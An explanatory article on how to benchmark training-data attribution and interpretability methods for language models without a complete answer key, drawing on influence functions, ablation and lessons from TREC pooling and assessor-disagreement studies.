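# How to benchmark attribution and interpretability tools when the right answers are unknown

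## What attribution and interpretability tools claim, and why the right answers cannot be listed

A large language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text. Its prediction rules come from a training procedure rather than from its developers. The procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model gives high probability to the words that come next in a very large collection of documents. Reading the parameters does not show why the model gives one answer and not another, and two families of tools are meant to explain this. Training data attribution tools score each training document by how responsible it is for a given output. Interpretability tools identify the internal parts of the model that produce the output.

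Engineers want attribution and interpretability tools to find mislabelled or harmful data, credit authors and check what a model has learned. All of these uses depend on the tool's accuracy. A benchmark measures accuracy by comparing the tool's output with an answer key, the set of documents or model parts that count as correct. Nobody has a complete key for a real language model.

### A list of documents and a circuit

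An attribution tool takes a prompt, a model's answer and the training documents, and ranks the documents by score. For a model that completes "Marie Curie was born in the city of" with "Warsaw", the top document might be a biography of Curie. Some top results have no obvious link to the answer. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) reports results from a method called TrackStar, run over all 365 million passages used to train a model with 8 billion parameters. For the answer that Cadillac was formed in Detroit, the top passage was a notice for a podcast about comics and gaming, which Chang and colleagues class as noise. For the answer that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, it was the label and date of a recording by an orchestra from Amsterdam. Here they suspect that the model had learned early in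 training that Munich is in Germany, so the passages responsible no longer stood out by the end. An odd-looking passage may therefore be the tool's mistake or a real but surprising cause, and reading the passage is not enough to tell which.

An interpretability tool instead produces a claim about what parts of a network do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the work as three steps: break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. A circuit is a subset of the parts and their connections that, according to the proposal, carries out a particular computation. Suppose a text mentions "Marie Curie" once and later reaches "Marie" again, and the model predicts "Curie". A well-known circuit for such copying consists of two attention heads, which are components that carry information from earlier positions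 in the text to later ones. One head marks each word with the word before it, so the first "Curie" is marked with "Marie". At the second "Marie", a head in a later layer finds the position with that mark and copies the word there, "Curie".

The usual test is ablation. Researchers replace a part's output with zero, its average output, or its output on some other text, and see whether the prediction changes. If the probability of "Curie" falls when they ablate the later head, that head matters. The circuit is enough if the model still predicts "Curie" when they ablate everything except the two heads.

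It is not obvious which parts to name in the first place. Single neurons serve badly, as Sharkey and colleagues explain, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of input. The sparse autoencoder is one attempt at better units. It is a second, smaller network that takes the model's internal activity at one point, a list of numbers $x$, and turns it into a longer list $f$ in which nearly every entry is zero, then rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$ from $f$. In its basic form, training minimises

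$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |f_i|,$$

where the first term punishes bad reconstruction and the second, with a weight $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses, punishes the use of many entries at once. The hope is that each entry, or feature, stands for one recognisable thing, such as a mention of a Polish city. Good reconstruction does not establish that.

### Three meanings of "relevant"

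An answer key for the Warsaw question has to contain the relevant documents, but "relevant" can mean that a document resembles the query, that it states the answer, or that the model would behave differently if trained without it. The table uses a hypothetical training set of five documents. Its last column is an assumption, since only retraining the model could provide the real values.

| Document | Shares most words with the query | States the birthplace | Removal makes "Warsaw" less likely |
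|---|---|---|---|
| A. "Marie Curie was born in 1867, the youngest of five children." | yes | no | no |
| B. "Maria Skłodowska, who later discovered radium, came into the world on Freta Street in Warsaw." | no | yes | no |
| C. "Marie Curie was born in the city of Warsaw." | yes | yes | no |
| D. "Polish scientists of that century mostly came from Warsaw." | no | no | yes |
| E. "Beetroot soup needs an hour on the stove." | no | no | no |

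B and C both state the fact, so the model can lose either one and still have the other. D never mentions Curie, but it is the only support for a guess the model falls back on with Polish names. Each column lists a different set.

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) formally defines the last two columns. A corroborative source supports the answer, whichever model gave it. A contributive source is defined by comparison with a model trained without it, so whether a source is contributive depends on the model. This definition also requires a decision about what counts as a difference. In the paper's example, a model gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometres. A source contributed to the content of that answer if removing it changes the answer to "at least 3,000 kilometers", but not if the new answer is "3,475,000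 meters", even though the probability of the original wording may have changed a good deal.

In practice, the text that states a fact may not be the text that most affects a model's answer. *TRAK* (2023), which introduces the attribution method of that name, describes an experiment with a small language model fine-tuned (trained further) on encyclopedia abstracts labelled with the facts they state. For 50 questions that the model answered correctly, the experimenters removed one of three groups of abstracts and repeated the fine-tuning. Accuracy fell by 34% without the abstracts that TRAK scored highest, by 10% without those most similar in wording to the questions, and by 12% without those labelled as stating the facts. The paper suggests that models combine facts (the largest pyramid is in Giza, Giza is in Egypt) or pick up patterns of phrasing. For example, a sentence saying that a person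 from Bulgaria is Bulgarian may help a model answer "Korean" to a similar question. Faulty labels could explain part of the result. Earlier training could too, since removing an abstract from fine-tuning may not remove the fact from the model. The original model had already been trained on a web corpus that includes all of Wikipedia, according to *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022).

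### Measuring resemblance

Search engines have long ranked documents by resemblance, and their methods serve as baselines for attribution tools. BM25 scores a document $d$ for a query $q$ by the words they share:

$$\text{score}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{idf}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,d)\,(k+1)}{f(t,d)+k\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{\text{avg}}\right)}$$

Here $f(t,d)$ is how many times the word $t$ occurs in the document, and $\text{idf}(t)$ is a weight that is large for rare words and small for common ones, so "Curie" counts for much more than "was". The length of the document is $|d|$ and the average length is $\text{avg}$. The constant $k$ limits how much repeating a word raises the score, and $b$ sets the penalty for long documents. In the example, BM25 ranks C first and gives B a low score.

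Embedding similarity can do better on B. A neural network turns each text into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings, and the score is the cosine of the angle between two lists, $u\cdot v/(\lVert u\rVert\lVert v\rVert)$. Chang and colleagues used an embedding model separate from the language model under study. Akyürek and colleagues took the numbers from inside the language model itself, so their score depends on the trained model, but it still measures similarity and does not estimate what would happen without the document.

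### Estimating influence

The direct test of influence is to remove a document, retrain and compare. Influence functions estimate the outcome without retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought them from statistics to modern machine learning. Write $L(z,\theta)$ for the loss, a measure of how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ predicts document $z$, and let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that minimise the average loss over $n$ training documents. Now give document $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$. The best parameters shift, and calculus gives the rate of the shift:

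$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Removing $z$ amounts to setting $\epsilon=-1/n$. The chain rule then carries the shift over to the loss on a query $q$, and the two minus signs cancel:

$$L(q,\hat\theta_{-z})-L(q,\hat\theta)\approx\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The left side is the change in the query's loss when training leaves out $z$, where $\hat\theta_{-z}$ are the parameters of the retrained model. On the right side, the gradients $\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)$ and $\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$ describe how the loss on the query and on the document changes with a small change in each parameter. The transpose, $\top$, makes the product a single number. The Hessian, $H$, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It measures how sharply that loss curves in each direction, and its inverse gives more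 weight to directions with little curvature. A positive result means that the document helped. Many papers drop the factor $1/n$, and some reverse the sign.

For example, a model with one parameter might predict the same number for every value, with half the squared error as the loss. If its 100 training values average 5, the best prediction is 5 and $H$ is 1. The gradient is $5-9=-4$ for a training value of 9 and $5-6=-1$ for a query value of 6. By the formula, leaving out the 9 should raise the query's loss by $(-4)(-1)/100=0.04$. Recomputing the average gives a rise of 0.041.

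Koh and Liang found a similarly close match for a simple classifier of handwritten digits. They also showed that influence differs from resemblance, since some training images of a 7 made the classifier less likely to recognise another 7. The method is harder to apply to large neural networks. Its derivation assumes that training has reached a true minimum with upward curvature in every direction. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues point out in *Under the Influence* (2026) that neural networks usually meet neither condition and that the standard repairs change the quantity being estimated. The Hessian is also too big to compute. For 8 billion parameters it would have $6.4\times10^{19}$ entries, so practical methods approximate it, and the crudest leave it out and compare gradients directly. Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied the technique to models of up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying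 Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), and acknowledge that for neural networks it poorly matches the effect of actually removing a training example. Influence scores therefore have to be checked against an independent measure.

### Why nobody can write the full list

To find every document that states Curie's birthplace, a person would have to read the whole corpus. At one passage a minute, without sleep, it would take almost 700 years to read the 365 million passages used to train Chang and colleagues' model, and other corpora contain billions of documents. Computers can search faster, but even Grosse and colleagues could score only a fraction of their training text.

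An exact list of influences would require retraining the model once per document, which means hundreds of millions of runs for that same corpus. In practice it would take even more, because two runs on the same data can give different outputs (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026, *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*). Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, made the exact comparison on a small scale. They trained 32 models of 124 million parameters from scratch, in groups identical except for one row of text in one batch, at step 200 of 9,536. Fifty steps later, models that had seen one of two prose passages predicted it measurably better than models that had not, by 0.039 nats (a unit of log-probability) for one passage and 0.044 for the other. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect either difference. This null result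 is informative for only one passage, because for the other the smallest effect they could have detected was 0.079 nats, more than the original gain. Still, a document can have a measurable effect that fades before anyone tests the finished model.

Redundancy makes the single-document test misleading even when it is carried out perfectly. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, observe that a fact like Curie's birthplace may appear in dozens of differently worded articles. If any one is removed, the others still supply the fact, so a list built from single removals would contain none of them. Removing them together would show their effect, but that requires knowing beforehand which documents belong to the group, and $n$ documents form $2^n$ possible groups.

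The group also includes documents that do not state the thing in question. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) tests this for 15 grammatical phenomena. For each one, the researchers used influence functions to find sentences that bear on the phenomenon only indirectly, removed them and retrained. Accuracy fell more than it did after removing a matched random group of sentences, for all 15 phenomena and in each of five models. The right answers are even harder to list for free-form writing, because a generated paragraph may mix facts, style and composition that correspond to no single training example, as *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) notes.

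Circuits raise the same difficulty inside the model. The smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model, has 144 attention heads. These form about $2\times10^{43}$ subsets, too many to ablate one by one, and more than one subset may reproduce the same behaviour.

### Scoring a ranked list

Two measures are standard for scoring a tool against an answer key, even an imperfect one. Precision@k is the share of the top $k$ results that are correct according to the key. Recall@k is the share of all correct items that appear in the top $k$. Suppose a tool ranks five documents in the order C, A, D, B, E, and $k=3$, so the top $k$ results are C, A and D.

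| Key | Correct documents | Precision@3 | Recall@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resembles the query | A, C | 2/3 | 1 |
| States the answer | B, C | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Changes the model | D | 1/3 | 1 |

The same ranking has perfect or middling recall depending on what counts as "relevant". Definitions of recall vary too. Yu and colleagues count the share of a fact's documents that a tool recovers, as in the table. Chang and colleagues give a query full credit if one supporting passage reaches the top ten, and *DataDignity* (2026) similarly accepts any valid version of the source. By that rule, the middle row would score 1. Recall also depends on the number of correct answers. Akyürek and colleagues tested invented facts with dozens of supporting sentences each, and one method had a Precision@10 of 99.5% but a Recall@10 of 8%, because ten places cannot hold all the correct sentences.

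A benchmark's answer key can be faulty in three ways. First, it may be incomplete, so a tool that ranks a correct answer first loses credit if the key's builders overlooked that answer. Second, the people or language models who decide what belongs in the key may be unreliable. Akyürek and colleagues give the example of Barack Obama's birth in Hawaii, which a reader can infer from "Obama was born in Honolulu". One judge may accept that sentence as support while another rejects it. Third, the labels may reward textual resemblance to the query. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) criticises earlier tests of fact attribution on these grounds. When the supporting documents repeat the query's words, BM25 can score well without any information about the model whose behaviour the test is meant to explain.

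## Judging only a pool of results: the TREC search evaluations

Search engine researchers faced the problem of incomplete answer keys decades before anyone traced a language model's output to its training data. To compare two search systems, they need a collection of documents, a set of queries and a list of the relevant documents for each query. When the first such collections appeared in the 1960s, people judged the relevance of every document to every query. In *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections*, Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007) note that this costs too much for all but very small collections.

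The usual substitute is pooling, which the information scientists Spärck Jones and van Rijsbergen suggested in 1975. Its best-known use is in the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly series of evaluations that began in 1992 under the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Each team runs its search system on the same queries and submits a ranked list of documents for each query. The organisers choose a depth $k$ and merge the top $k$ documents from many of the lists into a pool. An assessor reads each document in the pool and labels it relevant or not. Every document outside the pool counts as non-relevant, although nobody has read it.

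Pooling saves work because search systems tend to retrieve the same documents. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin, 2022) gives the figures for TREC-8, a 1999 collection of about 525,000 documents and 50 queries. For each query, the organisers pooled the top 100 documents from 71 submissions. If no two submissions had shared a document, each pool would have held 7,100 documents, but the largest held 2,992 and the smallest 1,046. The assessors made 86,830 judgments, whereas judging every document for every query would have required about 26 million.

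Because systems' results overlap, assessors also judge many documents that one system ranked below the pool depth but another ranked within it. TREC-COVID, a 2020 evaluation of search over coronavirus research, relied heavily on this. Its first round pooled only the top seven documents from one submission per team. Even so, most submissions had more than 20 of their top 50 documents judged for a typical query, as Roberts, Alam and colleagues (2021) report in *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic*.

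### How a pool distorts a score

Suppose a new method, which did not contribute to the pool, returns ten documents for a query. Six are relevant, but four of those six lie outside the pool. Only the other two count as relevant in the key, so the method's measured Precision@10 is 0.2 when it should be 0.6. An older method with three relevant documents, all in the pool, scores 0.3 and looks better. This penalty, called pooling bias, can only lower a new method's precision, so a win by the new method is still sound. Buckley and colleagues observe that the doubtful results are those in which a new method shows no improvement.

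Measured recall can also be too high. If a pool contains 20 relevant documents and a method finds 10 of them, its measured recall is 50%. But if the whole collection contains 100 relevant documents and the method found none of the other 80, its true recall is 10%. This error affects methods that contributed to the pool as well as newcomers. *Too many Relevants* (Voorhees, Craswell and Lin, 2022) reports that it became serious in TREC's 2021 Deep Learning track. Most queries had so many relevant documents that the judging budget ran out before the assessors had found an adequate sample, so recall was unreliable even for the systems that had supplied the pool. Precision near the top of the list did not help distinguish the systems, because many of them easily reached the maximum score.

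### Size, depth and variety

In 1998 the search researcher Justin Zobel devised a way to estimate pooling bias from existing judgments. For each submission, the tester deletes from the answer key the relevant documents that only this submission contributed, then rescores the submission as if it had arrived after the judging. A common, stricter version deletes everything that only the submission's team contributed. On the main TREC collections of the 1990s, scores changed by 0.5% to 2.2% on average, no more than they might with different assessors.

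Buckley and colleagues found a much larger effect in AQUAINT, a collection of about a million news articles that TREC used in 2005. The pool drew the top 55 documents from each of 50 submissions. Most systems gave heavy weight to words in the search topic's title, but Buckley had submitted one that searched instead for 250 words common in relevant documents from an older collection with the same topics. Its overall score was only slightly above the median, but 405 of the 2,750 documents it put into the pool were relevant documents that no other submission had contributed.

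The test recalculated this submission's mean average precision (MAP) as if it had come too late for the pool. Average precision for one query is the sum of the precision at the rank of each relevant document, divided by the number of relevant documents in the key. MAP is the mean over all queries. Without the submission's own contributions to the key, its MAP fell from 0.266 to 0.202, a loss of almost a quarter.

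Buckley and colleagues trace the problem to the size of the collection. A sensible search system puts documents that contain words from the topic's title at the top of its ranking. A larger collection has more of these documents, and they fill a pool of fixed depth before other kinds of relevant document can enter it. On average, a title word occurred in about 72% of AQUAINT's known relevant documents, compared with 59% for the same topics in the older collection, which was half the size. Among the documents that only Buckley's submission had found, the average was 53%. A pool depth that suits one collection may therefore be too shallow for a larger one.

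TREC also built collections from 25 million web pages, where title words were still very common a thousand places down the rankings. Yet on the 2005 version, the leave-out test showed an average change of only 3.9%. Most submissions started from the title words, so they missed the same documents, and removing one contributor at a time cannot reveal documents that all of them missed.

More recent search systems use neural networks, which can match a query to a document that shares few of its words. Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin used TREC-8 to test whether such systems find many relevant documents that older ones had overlooked. They ran three neural systems and two based on BM25, the word-matching formula, then pooled the top 50 documents from these five and from 52 old submissions that had not contributed to the original pool. Assessors judged 3,842 new documents and found 158 relevant ones.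 No system had retrieved more than 23 of these in its top 100 results, which is less than one for every two queries.

The researchers then ranked all 134 systems with the old key and again with the enlarged one. They compared the two rankings by Kendall's tau:

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D},$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs of systems in the same order in both rankings and $D$ the number in opposite orders. It was 0.9933 for MAP and 0.9991 for Precision@10. With 134 systems there are 8,911 pairs, so the enlarged key reversed about 30 pairs by the first measure and 4 by the second.

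This is good evidence for TREC-8, but its pool was unusually good. It was deep and included searches in which people had rewritten queries and looked for documents by hand. These searches alone supplied 1,131 of the 4,728 relevant documents in the original key, and the new pools would have recovered fewer than 100 of them. In addition, two of the three neural systems performed worse than plain BM25 because the researchers had not adapted them to news articles. Better neural systems might have found more, though Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin think it unlikely that any system would find enough to change its score materially.

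Shallow pools give a different result. In *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types*, Yilmaz, Craswell and colleagues (2020) used submissions to a 2019 TREC track whose official pools had a depth of ten and included both neural and traditional systems. They rebuilt the pools from one type of system at a time, using about half of the available submissions, and checked whether the reduced key ranked the remaining systems in the same order as the official key. The table gives the average tau for ranking neural systems. The measures are nDCG@10, which gives more credit to relevant documents near the top of the first ten, and mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which depends only on the position of the first relevant document.

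| Task and measure | Pool from traditional systems | Pool from neural systems |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, nDCG@10 | 0.681 | 0.836 |
| Documents, MRR | -0.120 | 0.635 |
| Passages, nDCG@10 | 0.574 | 0.874 |
| Passages, MRR | 0.004 | 0.810 |

The traditional pools ranked neural systems no better than chance when measured by MRR. Part of the gap may come from the number of submissions, since the document task had 27 neural ones and only 11 traditional ones, which made a traditional pool smaller as well as narrower. Still, the experiment closely resembles an attribution benchmark whose builders pool one family of methods and later score another.

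*Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of leaving out a whole family of systems. The researchers compared 11 systems on four collections. One was BM25, five used embeddings from different models, and five were hybrids that merged BM25 and embedding results. A language model judged every document that any system had placed in its top 100. For each of the six families (BM25 and the five embedding models), they then marked as non-relevant the documents that only that family had found, and counted the pairs of systems that changed places.

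| Collection | Documents | Pairs that swapped | Largest loss in nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiQA (financial questions) | 57,000 | 8 | 0.033 |
| TREC-COVID | 171,000 | 10 | 0.055 |
| FinRAGBench-V (financial reports) | 10,900 | 1 | 0.012 |
| Natural Questions (general knowledge) | 2.68 million | 0 | 0.008 |

The largest collection had no swaps. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to greater overlap between families there, so size alone does not predict the damage. The hybrids probably made the test less severe, because all five contained BM25 results and so the families overlapped by design. A method whose results are unlike any in the pool could lose more.

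### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to judge a random sample and correct for the odds of selection. If document $i$ has a known probability $\pi_i$ of entering the sample, each relevant document in the sample counts as $1/\pi_i$ documents. Li and Kanoulas (2017), in *Active Sampling for Large-scale Information Retrieval Evaluation*, give the resulting estimates of precision and of the total number of relevant documents, $R$:

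$$\widehat{P@k}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in S,\;r(i)\le k}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i},\qquad \hat R=\sum_{i\in S}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here $S$ is the sample, $r(i)$ is document $i$'s rank, and $y_i$ is 1 if the document is relevant and 0 otherwise. A relevant document contributes $1/\pi_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, which averages to 1, so the estimates are right on average no matter how few documents the assessors read.

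In the earlier example, six of the ten documents are relevant. If an assessor always reads the top two, which are relevant, and reads each of the other eight with probability 1/4, each relevant document sampled from those eight counts as four. On average, the sample contains one of the four remaining relevant documents, so the average estimate is $(2+4)/10=0.6$, the true value. For a single query, however, the sample has a 32% chance of containing none of the four, which gives an estimate of 0.2, and a 21% chance of containing two, which gives 1.0. Because single-query estimates vary this much, only an average over many queries is reliable.

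Better sampling plans reduce this noise. In *Unbiased Comparative Evaluation of Ranking Functions*, Schnabel and colleagues (2016) chose the sampling probabilities to suit the comparison being made, and generally needed at most half as many judgments as earlier sampling schemes. Li and Kanoulas update the probabilities as judgments arrive, drawing more documents from the systems that are doing well. The weights $1/\pi_i$ prevent this from favouring those systems.

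As Schnabel and colleagues state, the guarantee holds only if every relevant document that a system returns had some chance of being selected. Documents outside a pool have no chance of being sampled from it, and no weight can correct for that. Sampling from the whole collection meets the condition but is hardly practical for training data. Suppose 100 passages support a fact in a corpus of 365 million, the size that Chang and colleagues searched. A uniform sample of 10,000 passages would contain, on average, 0.003 of those 100, and any that did appear would each be counted as 36,500 passages.

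A compromise is to judge a shallow pool first and use it to plan a sample that reaches further down the rankings. The TREC 2006 Terabyte track tried this, and Soboroff (2007) reported that the sample ranked the systems somewhat differently from the pool.

Another remedy is to skip unjudged documents instead of counting them as non-relevant. In the example, the assessors had judged six of the new method's ten documents and found two relevant, so its precision becomes $2/6$, or 0.33. That is closer to the true value of 0.6 than the earlier 0.2, but still too low. Skipping assumes that the unjudged documents are relevant about as often as the judged ones, and here all four were relevant. *Remedies against the Vocabulary Gap in Information Retrieval* (2017) raises this objection from experience with a neural search model, arguing that newer methods are more likely to retrieve relevant documents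 that nobody has judged. Other measures, such as bpref, depend only on whether judged relevant documents rank above judged non-relevant ones. Li and Kanoulas point out that these may not capture the quality the evaluator cares about, and that some of them remain biased.

The most direct remedy is to judge the new documents whenever someone adds a method. When Nelson and colleagues did this, all 19 swaps disappeared. This was almost guaranteed, because restoring the missing judgments also restores the ranking they had used to count the swaps. But their work does show that the remedy has become affordable. They compared 62 configurations of search systems for a news search service over four weeks, and the language model made 766,350 judgments for about \$800. Judging each configuration separately would have taken almost 3.8 million judgments, so reusing them avoided about 80% of that work.

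Judging new documents requires a judge who stays available and consistent. For TREC-8, the original assessors were no longer available, so their replacements studied the old labels before starting. A fixed version of a language model is easier to keep available, but its labels may not match another judge's. On TREC-COVID, two language models gave different labels to 27% of documents, but their labels produced similar rankings of the systems (a rank correlation of 0.89 for nDCG@10).

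New judgments also change the scores of older methods. Their precision@k stays the same, because it depends only on their own top results, but their recall changes, because its denominator is the number of known relevant documents. Suppose that two queries have four known relevant documents each. Method A finds three for the first query and one for the second, and method B finds one and two, so average recall is 50% for A and 37.5% for B. A new method then finds eight more relevant documents for the first query. Average recall drops to 25% for A and 29% for B, so B now scores higher, although neither method's results have changed. In practice such reversals may be rare. Nelson and colleagues added their 11 systems in 500 random orders and saw reversals in nDCG@10 only between systems whose final scores differed by less than 0.001.

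Even then, recall is measured only against relevant documents that at least one method retrieved. If every method misses a relevant document, it stays out of the pool, and judging more of the pool won't find it.

### Pooling the results of attribution methods

A pooled attribution benchmark would take the top training documents from several attribution methods and ask a judge whether each one supports the model's answer. How well this works depends on whether the methods retrieve the same documents. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods from four families: lexical methods (based on shared words, like BM25), embedding methods, gradient methods, and methods that compare activity inside the language model. They fine-tuned seven language models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on each of five datasets,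 then measured how far the methods agreed on 1,000 random documents from each dataset.

Agreement between families was low. The rank correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible, and the pattern changed little across language models. Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two random documents another method would rank higher. Between families, only lexical and embedding methods predicted each other with an accuracy above 0.65, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

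That threshold is low. The prediction used a separate logistic regression for each test document, with the difference between two scores as its only input and no intercept. Such a regression can learn only whether the second method follows or reverses the first method's order. Its accuracy is therefore about $(1+|\tau|)/2$, so 0.65 corresponds to a tau of 0.3 or -0.3. Reversed rankings count as predictable, but they are useless for a pool because one method's top documents are at the bottom of the other's list.

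For pooling, the overlap at the top of the lists matters most. Using a model with 7 billion parameters, Schoenegger and Roth looked for the document on which each pair of methods shared the most of their top five results. Even in this best case, a method based on raw gradients and one based on BM25 shared only one result on four datasets and two on the fifth, a set of maths problems. The embedding method shared between two and four results with each of the other two.

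The fine-tuning behind these numbers changed only a small set of added parameters, and agreement might differ for a fully trained model. The lexical methods were also unusual. They compared a training document with the query by the two texts' word overlap with all the other documents, instead of scoring the document directly against the query. Ordinary BM25 might agree with gradients more or less than this version did.

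If the pattern holds, a pool built from one family will underrate methods from other families. Suppose that the builders pool BM25's top five results and later score a gradient method that shares one of them. The gradient method's Precision@5 cannot exceed 0.2, even if all five of its documents are relevant. A pool of lexical and embedding results would look more varied but could still favour documents that resemble the query, much as AQUAINT's pool favoured title words. Removing one method at a time might not reveal this bias, since the remaining methods would supply similar documents. Builders should therefore test the pool by leaving out whole families, as Nelson and colleagues did.

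Including every family in the pool reduces the bias, but pooling then saves fewer judgments. Two methods with the same top five documents need five judgments instead of ten, while two that share only one document need nine. Schoenegger and Roth found only moderate agreement on rankings within families, so new methods from a family already in the pool may also bring many unjudged documents. A benchmark could at least report how many of each method's top results lack a judgment. When those numbers differ widely between methods, Roberts and colleagues advise using measures that tolerate missing judgments or requiring a larger difference in scores before declaring a winner.

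In attribution, unlike in search, a document can shape an answer without stating it, like the sentence about Polish scientists that never mentions Curie. If a gradient method ranks such a document first, the judge will label it non-relevant, and the method will lose credit even though the document is in the pool and someone has read it. Judging every new result can therefore produce a fair answer key of supporting documents, but not of influential ones. Testing a document's influence requires retraining the model without it, which costs far more than the fraction of a cent spent on a relevance judgment.

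## Relevance judges who disagree: people and language models

A pool determines which documents a judge reads, but another judge might label the same documents differently. Disagreement makes individual labels in the answer key doubtful and may also change which method scores best. These two effects need separate measurements, because the methods can rank in the same order under both judges' labels even when the judges disagree about many documents.

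### Agreement on labels and agreement on rankings

Suppose that three attribution methods each return five documents for a query, with no document in common, and that two judges label all 15.

| Method and its documents | Relevant for judge A | Relevant for judge B | Precision@5, A | Precision@5, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (1 to 5) | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Embedding (6 to 10) | 6, 7, 8 | 8, 9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
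| BM25 (11 to 15) | 11, 12 | 11 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The judges give different labels to 7 of the 15 documents. Overlap is the number of documents that both judges call relevant, divided by the number that at least one of them calls relevant. Here it is 4/11, or 0.36. Overlap leaves out the documents that both judges reject. Counting them would make almost any two judges seem to agree, because they are the great majority of a real pool.

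Cohen's kappa keeps those documents but corrects for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

The share of documents with matching labels is $p_o$, here 8/15 or 0.533. The share expected to match by chance is $p_e$, calculated as if each judge gave as many relevant labels as before but assigned them at random. A marks 60% of the documents as relevant and B marks 40%, so $p_e=0.6\times0.4+0.4\times0.6=0.48$ and kappa is 0.10. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

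Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

The observed disagreement $D_o$ is 7/15, or 0.467. The expected disagreement $D_e$ is the probability that two labels drawn at random from all 30 differ, which is 0.517, so alpha is also 0.10. Alpha works with more than two judges and with missing labels. On a graded scale, it can also weight a difference of three grades more heavily than a difference of one.

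Both judges rank the gradient method first and BM25 last, so Kendall's tau between their rankings is 1, even though all three statistics suggest that these labels are poor. Judge B is stricter and takes 0.2 off every score, which leaves the differences between methods unchanged.

### Voorhees's test of the TREC assessors

Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, checked whether real assessors behave this way. The main test used 49 topics from TREC-4, each a query with a description of what the searcher wants. Each topic's writer labelled its pool. Two other assessors relabelled a sample of at most 200 documents the writer had accepted and 200 the writer had rejected. According to NIST, 14 assessors took part. Voorhees dropped one topic because one of the new assessors found nothing relevant.

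The new assessors' overlaps with the original one were 0.421 and 0.494. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) points out that even these figures are too high for the pool as a whole. The sample held about 91% of the documents the original assessor had accepted but only 14% of the others, so it left out many documents that only a new assessor would have accepted. Extrapolated to the whole pool, the overlaps are 0.295 and 0.350. Raw agreement is a bad guide because it counts the documents that both assessors reject. By the same extrapolation, the original assessor and the first new one would have agreed on about 91% of the pool, but only because both would have rejected 87% of it.

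Voorhees then built many answer keys by choosing one of the three assessors for each topic, and ranked the TREC-4 systems by mean average precision under each key. NIST reports an average tau of 0.938 between the resulting rankings. The share of pairs in opposite orders is $(1-\tau)/2$, so on average two such keys rank roughly 3% of the pairs of systems in opposite orders. Results were similar with other measures, other sets of topics, and keys that combined several assessors' opinions. They were also similar with a second set of TREC-6 labels, which a University of Waterloo team had made while building its own search results, even though the overlap between these labels and the official ones was only 0.33.

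The scores themselves did change with the assessor. Voorhees's *Philosophy of IR Evaluation* therefore treats scores as meaningful only for comparing systems on the same collection. By that standard, a Precision@10 of 0.6 supports the claim that a method beats another one with 0.4 under the same answer key, but it does not establish that 60% of the first method's results are correct.

Newer collections have short passages, four relevance grades and no description of what the searcher wants. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on one of these, the passage collection of TREC's 2019 Deep Learning track. Eight search researchers relabelled passages for its 43 queries, with two researchers on each query. Kappa between the old and new labels was between 0.11 and 0.19 on the four grades, and about 0.3 after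 merging the grades into two. Much of the disagreement arose because the queries could be read in different ways. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", one annotator imagined a worried sibling, while another imagined a medical reader who needed only the types and so rejected nearly every passage. The average tau between system rankings was still 0.897, which means that about 5% of pairs were in opposite orders.

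### When the errors favour one kind of method

These results depend on how a judge's errors fall across the methods. Suppose that a fraction $P$ of a method's results are truly relevant. The judge accepts a share $s$ of the relevant results and a share $f$ of the others. On average, the measured precision is

$$sP+f(1-P)=f+(s-f)P.$$

If $s$ and $f$ are the same for every method, and $s$ is larger than $f$, the methods stay in the same order but the gaps between them shrink. With $s=0.6$ and $f=0.1$, methods with true precisions of 0.5 and 0.3 score 0.35 and 0.25. Chance is more likely to reverse the smaller gap, but a benchmark can compensate by using more queries.

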